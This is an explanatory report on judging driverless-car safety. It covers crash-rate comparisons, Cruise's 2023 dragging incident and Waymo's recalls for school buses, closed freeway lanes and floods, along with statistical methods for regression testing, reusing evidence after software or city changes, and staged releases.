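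The IIHS study found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to police, nearly all in 2023. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. The difference could be due to chance because the numbers are so small. Without mileage data, the researchers could not tell which company had the higher crash rate. They found only ten reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including those with a safety driver.

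Cruise once published its own comparison, covering its first million miles. It used a human benchmark of one crash per 15,414 miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco, or about 65 per million. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind that figure make human drivers look more dangerous than they are. A company that chooses its own benchmark and releases little data can make its fleet look safer than it is, so Waymo's downloadable files, which let others check its results, matter more than its percentages.

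IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its miles by month and place, and separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want NHTSA to identify one main record for each crash, adopt the injury scale that police use, and record whether a remote worker was controlling the car or only giving advice. Companies already have this information. Three researchers could just about handle the crashes of 2021 to 2024 by reading hundreds of descriptions by hand, but this method will not keep up with fleets of tens of thousands of cars.

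## Finding and correcting rare failures in service

Comparing crash rates comes too late to stop a fault in vehicles already on the road, and it misses failures that cause no crash, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus. Operators therefore need a second process that starts from a single unusual event and aims to end with evidence that such events have stopped.

### The monitoring loop

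The routine has eight steps.

1. Someone or something detects the event. The car's software can flag contacts, near misses, hard braking and long stops, while passengers, police and roadside cameras catch things the car did not notice.
2. Safety staff judge how bad it could have been. An empty robotaxi that enters a closed lane at night may do no harm, but a road crew could have been standing there.
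3. Engineers search the fleet's logs for similar events, because the one that came to light may be the twentieth.
4. The company keeps its cars away from the road type, area, weather or time of day concerned until it understands the problem.
5. Engineers find the cause and change the software, the map or the instructions to staff.
6. They replay the original events with the change in place, then run the ordinary test library to see whether it broke anything else.
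7. The company releases the change to a few cars and then to the rest.
8. Staff keep counting, to confirm that the failure has become as rare as they expected.

People outside the company learn of failures much more slowly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in a public database built largely from news reports and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would drive nearly 100 million miles in that time.

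### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

One of the most serious failures of a driverless car occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull over after such a collision, so it drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

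Cruise met with California's DMV the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection, and that none of them said aloud that the car had dragged her. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

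The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing misrepresentation as one of its reasons. Two weeks later, 36 days after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service, so the fix was never tested in that service.

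Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small pilot fleet would probably never encounter such a fault, but a fleet the size of Waymo's would encounter it every two and a half to 25 weeks.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while children could still have been crossing.

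Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This feature was harmless until engineers changed a separate part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend, in a release dated 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

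The recall report and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) give these dates.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring picks up the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
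| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the update of the last car. The chronology lists no restriction on driving during that time. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so. The district also complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to GovTech.

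A later case supports the district's complaint, though it also involved a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

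The software fault from September had no obvious role here. The car stopped, and then a human gave it false information. A company that tracked only the original bug could record the fix as successful while its cars kept passing school buses for another reason.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it happened after 17 November 2025. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix included most of a school year. If 40 incidents came before the fix and 60 in the eight school months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 7.5, even with a larger fleet. But cars that still regularly pass school buses a year after the company declared the problem remedied have not been adequately fixed.

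### A worked safety indicator

A safety performance indicator can show when such a failure returns, whatever the cause. Suppose the claim is that the cars illegally pass a school bus in no more than one of every 1,000 encounters with a bus whose signals are active. The indicator is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of these encounters.

In this invented example, the fleet meets 500 such buses a week, so it should average 0.5 passes a week if the claim is true. The company sets the alarm at four passes in one week. The Poisson distribution gives the chance that the alarm goes off.

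| True rate per 1,000 encounters | Expected passes a week | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 73% |

If a bad release makes the cars ten times worse, the company will probably know within a week and almost certainly within two or three. If they become only three times worse, the alarm takes about 15 weeks on average. A second alarm, triggered by 14 passes in 13 weeks, would have a 92% chance of catching that deterioration within the 13 weeks and would go off by mistake in fewer than 1% of such periods.

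When the alarm goes off, the company should treat the claim in the safety case as unsupported and suspend whatever depends on it, which here would be driving on school routes at school times. The company should decide on this response in advance, as it does with its other stopping rules.

The number of encounters with school buses matters as much as the number of illegal passes, because a raw count of passes would rise every August when schools reopen and fall to zero at Christmas. Encounters also matter when confirming a fix. Waymo received 12 citations in the roughly seven weeks before it finished updating its cars, or 1.7 a week. By the 3/n rule, about two weeks without a citation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen, but showing a tenfold fall would take about 18 such weeks. These weeks count only if buses are running and someone is watching for violations. The stop-arm cameras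 on Austin's buses are a useful check on Waymo's own detection because the company does not control them.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures came in two groups, the first of which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

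Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the seven cars, said that it reached 70 mph in the closed lane and that nobody answered the call for help, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 16 June it began installing new software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car if it might be in one. It finished updating the cars six weeks after the Bay Area events. Some freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and the general return followed at the end of July.

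The fix did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from Waymo's filing that eight more occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another car briefly used the shoulder, apparently trying to get around a California Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

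Starting 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing on the state's freeways because its cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV pointed out that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has solved the problem.

Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Most of its service could continue because it had been driving on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

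Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the June software made any difference. The summer recall report lists 13 cars that entered construction zones, and the November filing lists 11 incidents. Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the second period, which would mean its incident rate fell, but it has not published the mileage needed to check.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The failure was in how the software responded to the water after detecting it.

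Waymo restricted driving the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that might flood. Four days later, it decided on a recall. Nobody was hurt. The company told The Next Web (2026) that it had found "an area of improvement". Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, and NHTSA requires it to amend its recall report when it has one.

The quick restriction was the right response, and much better than the eight weeks of unrestricted driving around school buses. But the restriction works only if the forecast and the map are right, and a blocked drain can flood an underpass when no flood is forecast.

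### What a software recall means

In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. The owner of an ordinary car takes it to a dealer for the repair. Waymo owns its fleet and updates it remotely, so a recall may be only paperwork for a repair it has already made. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the school bus recall took 3,067 robotaxis off the road, but all of them had received the new software weeks earlier.

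NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is a more extreme example. Waymo submitted it in May 2025 for software it had replaced the previous November. That recall and later ones cover the following defects.

| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy when Waymo reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Already installed |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars could pass stopped school buses | Already installed |
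| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars could enter flooded lanes on faster roads | Restriction only |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed | Software fix, complete by 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could enter and stay in closed freeway lanes | Restriction only |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars might not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Already installed |

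The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how serious a defect is. Each recall covers nearly every car running the software, so the totals mostly track the growth of the fleet. Recalls are still useful to outsiders because the company must publicly state a cause and dates. NHTSA can later hold the company to those statements, as it is now doing with the school buses.

### When every car has the same fault

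The entries into closed lanes also show how failures cluster in a fleet whose cars share software and maps. Five of the April entries happened on one day, all seven May entries on another, and three of the November entries on a third.

Shared software also has an advantage here, if the company acts quickly. The first car to end up on the wrong side of the cones could mark that stretch as closed on the map the whole fleet uses. If this had happened within a few minutes, some of the other six cars in May might have stayed out. Fleet-wide faults therefore need an automatic response to a single event, without waiting for a committee to meet.

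The cars also share remote assistance, which has limited capacity. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said three days later that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. So many requests came in at once that responses were delayed, and cars stood waiting in streets already jammed. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

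Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. A simple calculation shows why the rule became a problem. Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and five remote workers who can each answer one request a minute, or 300 an hour in total. On a normal day, the cars average 10 mph and ask for help once every 200 miles, roughly Waymo's rate in California. The cars therefore make 40 requests an hour, and the workers are idle most of the time.

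Then the lights go out. Each moving car now reaches a dark junction every ten minutes and asks for help at one in five of them, which is 1.2 requests an hour per car, or 960 for the fleet. The queue grows until the cars still moving generate only as many requests as the workers can answer:

300 / 1.2 = 250 cars

The other 550 cars are stopped in the road, each waiting nearly two hours for an answer. The company would need 16 workers to keep up. It could also have the cars send requests at only one dark junction in 20, which would cut demand to 240 requests an hour.

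Waymo chose to have its cars request confirmation less often. It said it was updating the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that the cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This is probably the better remedy, but it relies on the car's judgment in the same cases where the car used to request confirmation. Only another large power cut, or a realistic simulation of one, can test whether it works.

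California's 2026 rules let emergency officials electronically ask a company to direct its fleet, within two minutes, to leave or avoid an area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That should help at a fire, but it would help less in a power cut if the cars are already stuck waiting for assistance.

More remote workers would not have prevented all of these failures. Yoshida and Koopman argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that a car must recognise a situation it cannot handle before the situation becomes dangerous, and that the people it calls must have the skills, information and authority to resolve it. The Waymo in San Antonio detected the flood but did not stop for it. The cars in the construction zones often did not detect that they were in one. In Austin, the car asked a remote worker the right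 question in time but received the wrong answer. A safer design would require stronger evidence for a car to proceed past a school bus than to keep waiting, since an unnecessary wait lasts only a minute but proceeding wrongly could kill a child.

### Early warning or public experiment

Waymo can make a reasonable case that the staged system is working. Its filings report no collisions from the school bus fault or in the closed freeway lanes, and the flooded car was empty. The company found the first school bus case itself and, within eight weeks, fixed the cause it had identified. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo described the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. When the school bus recall became news, the company cited its strong safety record, which the crash data support.

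Yoshida and Koopman write that public trust has weakened after hundreds of millions of miles and "promised fixes that don't really work". In their view, a low crash rate is a minimum requirement and does not excuse driving that would be reckless in a person. They want companies to explain the cause of each incident, say what they are doing about it, and publish a dashboard that shows whether things are improving. They also think developers will never find every unusual situation in advance, so companies should stop playing down how much their cars depend on people.

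The absence of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than Waymo's supporters think. Austin's school district counted 20 illegal passes in the first months of the school year, with no collision. If each pass had a 14% chance of hitting someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of 20 passes without a collision. The real danger is surely far lower, because the cars' sensors were still scanning for pedestrians, but the record of passes adds very little evidence for that.

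Encounters with school buses are also foreseeable, so a company shouldn't need millions of miles of driving to discover them. It can hire a bus, park it on a test track with its lights flashing, and test every new release against it. It can test cones and closure signs the same way, and it can overload its remote assistance desk with simulated requests without putting a car on the road. However, failures look more foreseeable after they happen, and a developer that tried to stage every situation in the driver's handbook, in every combination, before carrying a passenger would never start service.

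The first failure of each kind is therefore easier to excuse than the ones that followed. Before May 2026, Waymo could say that it did not know its cars would drive between cones at speed. By October it knew about the problem and had returned the cars to freeways with a fix that failed in front of road crews. Those crews had not agreed to be part of the test, and keeping the cars on surface streets for a few more months would have made some trips longer and lost Waymo some revenue. The early-warning argument is sound only if the company restricts operation as soon as it gets the warning and lifts the restriction on evidence that the fix works. Waymo restricted operation promptly for floods and freeways but not for school buses, and it returned to freeways in the summer without adequate evidence that its fix worked.

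## Extending the service and updating the software

A safety record describes how one version of the software drove in one set of conditions. Both change as a service grows, so at every step the developer has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

Suppose engineers sort a car's miles into types of condition, such as dry suburban streets or a city centre in rain. The overall crash rate is then:

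crash rate = Σ tᵢqᵢ

Here tᵢ is the share of miles driven in condition i, and qᵢ is the software's crash rate in that condition. Extending the service changes the shares and may add conditions in which the car has no record. A software update can change every crash rate.

### How retraining breaks things that used to work

An engineer who edits a hand-written rule about construction zones can usually find the other code that depends on it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all driving situations, so training it to handle construction zones better also affects how it handles cyclists. Because training reduces the average error, the network can get worse at handling a rare situation as long as it improves by more on common ones.

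Suppose the old version makes 3.1 serious errors per million miles: 2.0 in construction zones, 0.1 near cyclists at night and 1.0 elsewhere. Engineers retrain it with thousands of extra construction scenes, and the figures become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. The total has fallen by about a third, but the car now makes four times as many errors near cyclists at night. Engineers call such a loss a regression, and Waymo's school bus failure was another example.

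To catch regressions, engineers run the old and new versions through the same scenarios and compare the results one by one. Suppose the old version fails 130 of 13,000 scenarios and the new one fails 104, a 20% reduction. If the new version fixed 60 of the old failures, it must also have introduced 34 new ones. Those 34 deserve more attention than the total, especially if most of them involve cyclists.

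Every failure on the road should become a permanent test, with variations in speed, light and position so that a new software version can't pass by handling only the original event. The test has to cover the complete software, because the school bus fault came from how two parts worked together.

Chance can hide a real failure or produce a false alarm. If simulated traffic behaves randomly and the new version fails a scenario 10% of the time, engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they run a separate test at the 5% significance level on each group in a library of 35 scenario groups, like Waymo's, a version no worse than the old one has an 83% chance of failing at least one group, assuming the results are independent. Engineers who see false alarms with most releases will learn to dismiss alarms, when it would be better to rerun the failed group on new scenarios.

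### Confidence in improvement

Regression tests cover only situations that engineers have thought of or encountered. The old version's road record covers more, and since 2020 researchers at City, University of London have studied how much of that record an assessor may carry over to a new version or place. Engineers often argue informally that the old combination of software and conditions (A) has a good record and the new one (B) is no worse, so B is safe too. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) calls the belief that B is no worse "confidence in improvement" and gives it a probability, φ. This probability is below 100% because, for instance, bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs.

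The argument can fail even when φ is 100%. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor who is certain the new system is better still can't safely reuse the old system's probabilities as the starting point for the new one. In an invented example, the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the old system, A, has a fault that causes one crash per million miles, and a 90% chance that it has no fault. In the new system, B, engineers have made any such fault cause crashes a tenth as often, so B is certainly no worse. After B drives five million miles without a crash, reusing A's probabilities gives an expected rate of 0.0007 crashes per million miles. The correct figure is 0.0063, more than eight times higher, because the improvement also made the fault harder to find by driving.

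Salako and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method used earlier, to a car that moves from City A to City B. For each city, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal of a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. The assessor is also 95% confident that B is no more dangerous for the car than A. The company wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe in B as human drivers, whose death rate is rounded here to one per 100 million miles.

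With no record from City A, approval in City B requires 75.5 million miles there without a death. By Salako and colleagues' formula, 460 million fatality-free miles in City A reduce that requirement to about 17 million. Ten billion would raise it to about 112 million, so a record that long in City A makes approval in City B harder.

This odd result arises because the assessor didn't specify which kinds of car the 5% doubt about B applies to. The worst case therefore concentrates the doubt on a car that is almost perfect in A and slightly too dangerous in B, and such a car would produce a very long clean record in A. Nobody has ten billion clean miles, but the example shows that the belief "B is probably no worse" is too vague for a clean record in A to be much evidence of safety in B.

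### The theorem

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, close the gap with a stronger belief that they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be φ confident that B is no worse than A whatever A's true failure rate turns out to be:

P(X_B ≤ X_A | X_A = x) = φ, for every x

X_A and X_B are the unknown failure rates. The assessor also has some confidence θ, lower than φ, that each system meets the engineering goal ε. Suppose neither A nor B has failed. As A's clean record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence that B's rate is at most p, after n clean miles in B, approaches:

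φe^(−εn) / [φe^(−εn) + (1 − φ)e^(−pn)]

(The theorem counts trips or other separate demands. For small rates per mile, the exponentials are almost exact.)

This is the earlier formula for a single system, with φ in place of θ. With a long enough clean record, the assessor can replace the belief that the car is extremely safe with the belief that the change did no harm, which is often much easier to defend.

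The earlier assessor, who was 50% confident that the car met its goal, needed 273 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence that it matched human drivers. If A has an unlimited clean record and φ is 90%, the same assessor needs 69 million clean miles from B. If φ is 95%, the assessor needs none, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator could then, in theory, skip road testing of B.

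That should concern a regulator, because the conclusion now depends on φ. If the evidence justifies a φ of only 80%, the company needs 144 million miles instead of none. Driving in B may not expose the mistake. A new version exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, although one ten times as dangerous would almost certainly have a death over that distance. The formula also gives no estimate of how dangerous B is if the belief is wrong.

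"Unlimited" is also a demanding condition. With θ at 50% and φ at 90%, the same worst-case reasoning requires about 400 million clean miles before the guarantee comes within a percentage point of its limit. Waymo would need almost two years to drive that far and would replace its software many times in that period. If each of twelve updates has an independent 98% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none does harm is only 78%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave such sequences of changes to future work.

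An update can plausibly improve safety in every situation if it repairs a known defect or adds an independent monitor that can stop the car, though even a monitor can cause harm on a road by braking needlessly. Such improvement is much less plausible for a retrained network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that relying on data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what changed inside them.

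A developer could base φ on experience with earlier releases that passed the same tests, but supporting a φ of 95% with 95% confidence would take 59 releases in a row without a harmful one, or about five years of monthly updates. The developer would also have to know that none of those releases had done harm, and a month of driving is too short to establish that for severe crashes. For retrained networks, then, the theorem is more useful for showing what a company would have to prove than for approving releases. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, find that evidence from before a change still helps, and that it helps most soon after the change, while the new record is short.

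### Atlanta as a new city

When a service moves to a new city with the same software, its crash rates in familiar conditions may stay the same, but the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a car has 0.4 injury crashes per million miles in suburbs and 1.5 downtown. If 20% of its miles are downtown, its overall rate is 0.62. In a new city where that share is 50%, engineers should expect 0.95 even if the car drives exactly as well as before. They can measure the new mix with human drivers at the wheel, but they have no earlier crash rate to use for an unusual local junction.

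Waymo's record in Atlanta is a good test of whether safety evidence from one city applies in another. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles there without a driver, according to CleanTechnica. They had 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have had, and both reductions were statistically significant.

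At Waymo's benchmark rate for the city, human drivers would have had about 35 injury crashes over that distance, so the reduction implies about five for Waymo. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is between about 67% and 95%. This range doesn't account for error in the benchmark, which is high in Atlanta, but the benchmark would have to be about three times too high to remove the advantage.

For serious injuries, however, the earlier calculation showed that Waymo's clean record in Atlanta is too short to rule out luck, so the safety claim there still depends mostly on data from the other cities.

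A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose the serious-injury rate in Atlanta is either the same as in Waymo's other cities, about 0.011 per million miles, or the same as for human drivers, about 0.22. Someone who was 90% confident of the lower rate beforehand should be about 97% confident after 5.4 million clean miles. Someone who started at 50% should be only about 76% confident. (The City theorem doesn't apply directly, because Waymo's earlier record contains serious crashes.)

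The higher starting figure is reasonable because Waymo's injury rate in Atlanta is within the range of its other cities. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan told Waymo that such consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. But Waymo chose these cities, and none has a northern winter, so the consistency is weaker evidence about safety in Boston in January.

### Other kinds of expansion

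The old record is worth more for some changes than for others.

| Change | Evidence that mostly transfers | Evidence to gather afresh | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| New city | Ordinary manoeuvres, vehicle hardware | Junctions, signals, local driving habits, emergency vehicles | Mapping, local simulation, supervised driving |
| Freeway | Detection of vehicles, lane keeping | Long-range detection, merging, closed lanes, breakdowns at speed | High-speed track tests, supervised driving, employee rides |
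| Snow | Maps, traffic rules | Sensor performance, grip, hidden lane markings | Winter test seasons, slippery tracks, weather limits |
| New vehicle | Scenario library, maps, data on other road users | Sensor views, braking, steering, hardware faults | Converted recordings, track tests, both vehicles on the same routes |
| Left-hand traffic | Object detection, vehicle hardware | Turns, roundabouts, signs, where to look for danger | Manual driving, local simulation, supervised driving |
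| Larger fleet | Driving record on the same streets | Remote assistance, shared faults, robotaxis meeting each other | Load tests, failure drills, gradual growth |

Extending service to freeways requires new evidence, partly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking firmly at 4 m/s², a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 30 mph and 106 metres from 65 mph, so it has to recognise a stationary obstacle almost five times as far away. The fallback also changes, because stopping in the lane is a nuisance on a side street but can kill someone on a freeway. Waymo suspended its freeway service after years of good results on surface streets, where its cars could learn little about handling closed lanes at high speed.

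After a change in weather, how much the earlier driving evidence counts depends on the direction of the change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drives in a city through autumn and winter, then continues into spring and summer with the same software. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, which they use to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence in the target is 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios, which add about as much confidence as 120 more summer scenarios would.

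A ratio of eight to one is useful but modest, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The same belief can't be defended for a move from summer to winter, because a car that needs 11 metres to stop from 30 mph on a dry road may need 45 on packed snow. Most companies begin in fair weather, which is sensible for the public but means their early miles count for little later. A developer that misses a winter of testing has to wait a year or find snow elsewhere.

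Changing the vehicle can invalidate safety evidence gathered on the old one, even if the driving software stays the same. If designers move a lidar lower, the car may detect a child beside the bumper sooner and a motorcycle behind a van later. Engineers can convert old recordings to approximate the new sensor positions, but they cannot recover anything the old sensors did not record. Driving both vehicles on the same routes reveals some of the differences, but only physical tests can show whether the new brakes deliver the performance the software was built for.

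Rare faults occur more often in a larger fleet, even if each car drives exactly as well as before. A fault that occurs every six months in a fleet of 4,000 cars would occur about every five weeks in a fleet of 20,000. Doubling the number of robotaxis on the same streets also roughly quadruples how often two of them meet. If each stops to let the other go first, a courtesy that worked in a small fleet can block a street as the fleet grows. The company can simulate these encounters before it buys the cars.

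### London and Munich

In October 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it intended to offer rides in London with no human behind the wheel in 2026. Moving from San Francisco or Phoenix to London means adapting to left-hand traffic, different law and different road users all at once.

Manual driving began that December, according to Just Auto's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) reported that by late January about 24 cars were collecting data and mapping the streets, all driven by people. Waymo also tested on a closed course and trained its software in a simulated London. In April it let the software drive on public roads with trained specialists in the driver's seat.

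Waymo had by then manually driven "tens of thousands of miles" in London. That distance is useful for learning the street layout and common hazards, but not rare ones. A car that drives 50,000 miles has only a 39% chance of meeting a situation that occurs on average once every 100,000 miles. The company's announcement also cited its American safety record, which is a reason to expect competent software but includes no driving on British roads.

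Some of what the cars must learn is mundane. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, the journalist Saskia Koopman quotes Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, on sirens that sound different in each city and flashing lights that mean different things. If a car cannot tell whether someone directing it through a red light has authority, it can request help from a remote worker. Waymo trains with local emergency services months before a launch, and Panigrahi said the London service would start in a smaller area with a few cars. During testing in Shoreditch, residents complained about Waymo cars repeatedly reversing down a narrow street at night, and the company now avoids the street.

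Removing the driver requires a permit under a scheme that opened on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that by early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, but their cars were licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a driver ready to intervene. Popa says the driver is there for legal rather than technical reasons. The licence does require a driver, but the companies chose to operate under it, so the service doesn't show that the software could drive without one.

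Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blames the delay on infighting at Transport for London, minor technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall. At the start of November, Uber and Wayve's rides still had drivers. A London Assembly committee wants Transport for London to control permits and fleet sizes under rules planned for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). A cap would suit a cautious rollout if the city raised it on evidence of safety, but the city could just as easily base it on congestion or the interests of taxi drivers.

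Munich is at an earlier stage. Waymo will begin there with manual driving and mapping, and plans to carry the public towards the end of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes*. Waymo's experience in London suggests that this date is uncertain. Germans drive on the right, so Waymo won't have to adapt to driving on the left, but it still needs approval from local, state and federal officials.

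### Releasing an update in stages

A company can install a new version on a few cars while the rest keep the old one. This is a much better experiment than comparing two cities. If the company picks the cars at random and sends both groups to the same streets at the same hours, a difference between their records probably comes from the software.

How long must the first group run? Suppose the company wants to detect a doubling in the rate of some event, and the rest of the fleet is large enough to make the old rate well known. The group should drive until the old version would have had nine such events on average, and the company should halt the release if it counts 15 or more. By the Poisson distribution, an unchanged version has a 4% chance of reaching 15, and a version with twice the rate has a 79% chance. The distance needed is therefore:

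n = 9 / λ

Here λ is the old rate per mile. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars each drive about 1,000 miles a week, so a first group of 40 cars would drive about 40,000 miles a week. The hard-braking rate below is invented, and the other rates follow from Waymo's published figures.

| Event | Old rate | Miles needed | Time for 40 cars | Time for all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for remote assistance | 1 per 200 miles | 1,800 | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
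| Hard braking | 1 per 10,000 miles | 90,000 | 16 days | 4 hours |
| Injury crash | 0.67 per million miles | 13 million | 6 years | 3 weeks |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.011 per million miles | 810 million | 390 years | 4 years |

A small first group of vehicles can therefore reveal a change in common events within days or weeks, but not a change in injuries. Even the whole fleet would take about three weeks to detect a doubling of injury crashes, and a company with monthly releases would by then be nearly ready to install the next version. Engineers have to judge the risk of severe crashes mostly from tests before the release and from common events that they have reason to think are related to crashes.

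Broad totals can also hide a regression. If encounters with cyclists cause 5% of hard-braking events, an update that doubles those events raises the total by only 5%, and detecting that increase takes about 25 million miles. If the cyclist events are counted separately, detecting the doubling takes 1.8 million miles. Engineers should choose these separate counts before the release, because a search through hundreds of categories afterwards will almost always find one that has doubled by chance.

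The first group of cars also has to encounter the conditions in which the new version might fail. A two-week trial in July will include hardly any encounters with school buses, no matter how many cars take part. The company can extend the trial into the school term, stage the encounters on a track, or keep the new version off school routes until it has been tested there.

Repairs are harder to release in stages. If a company first tries a fix on 40 cars in a fleet of 4,000, the other 3,960 still have the fault, but sending the fix to every car at once could introduce a worse fault across the fleet. Keeping all the cars away from the conditions that trigger the original fault removes most of the urgency.
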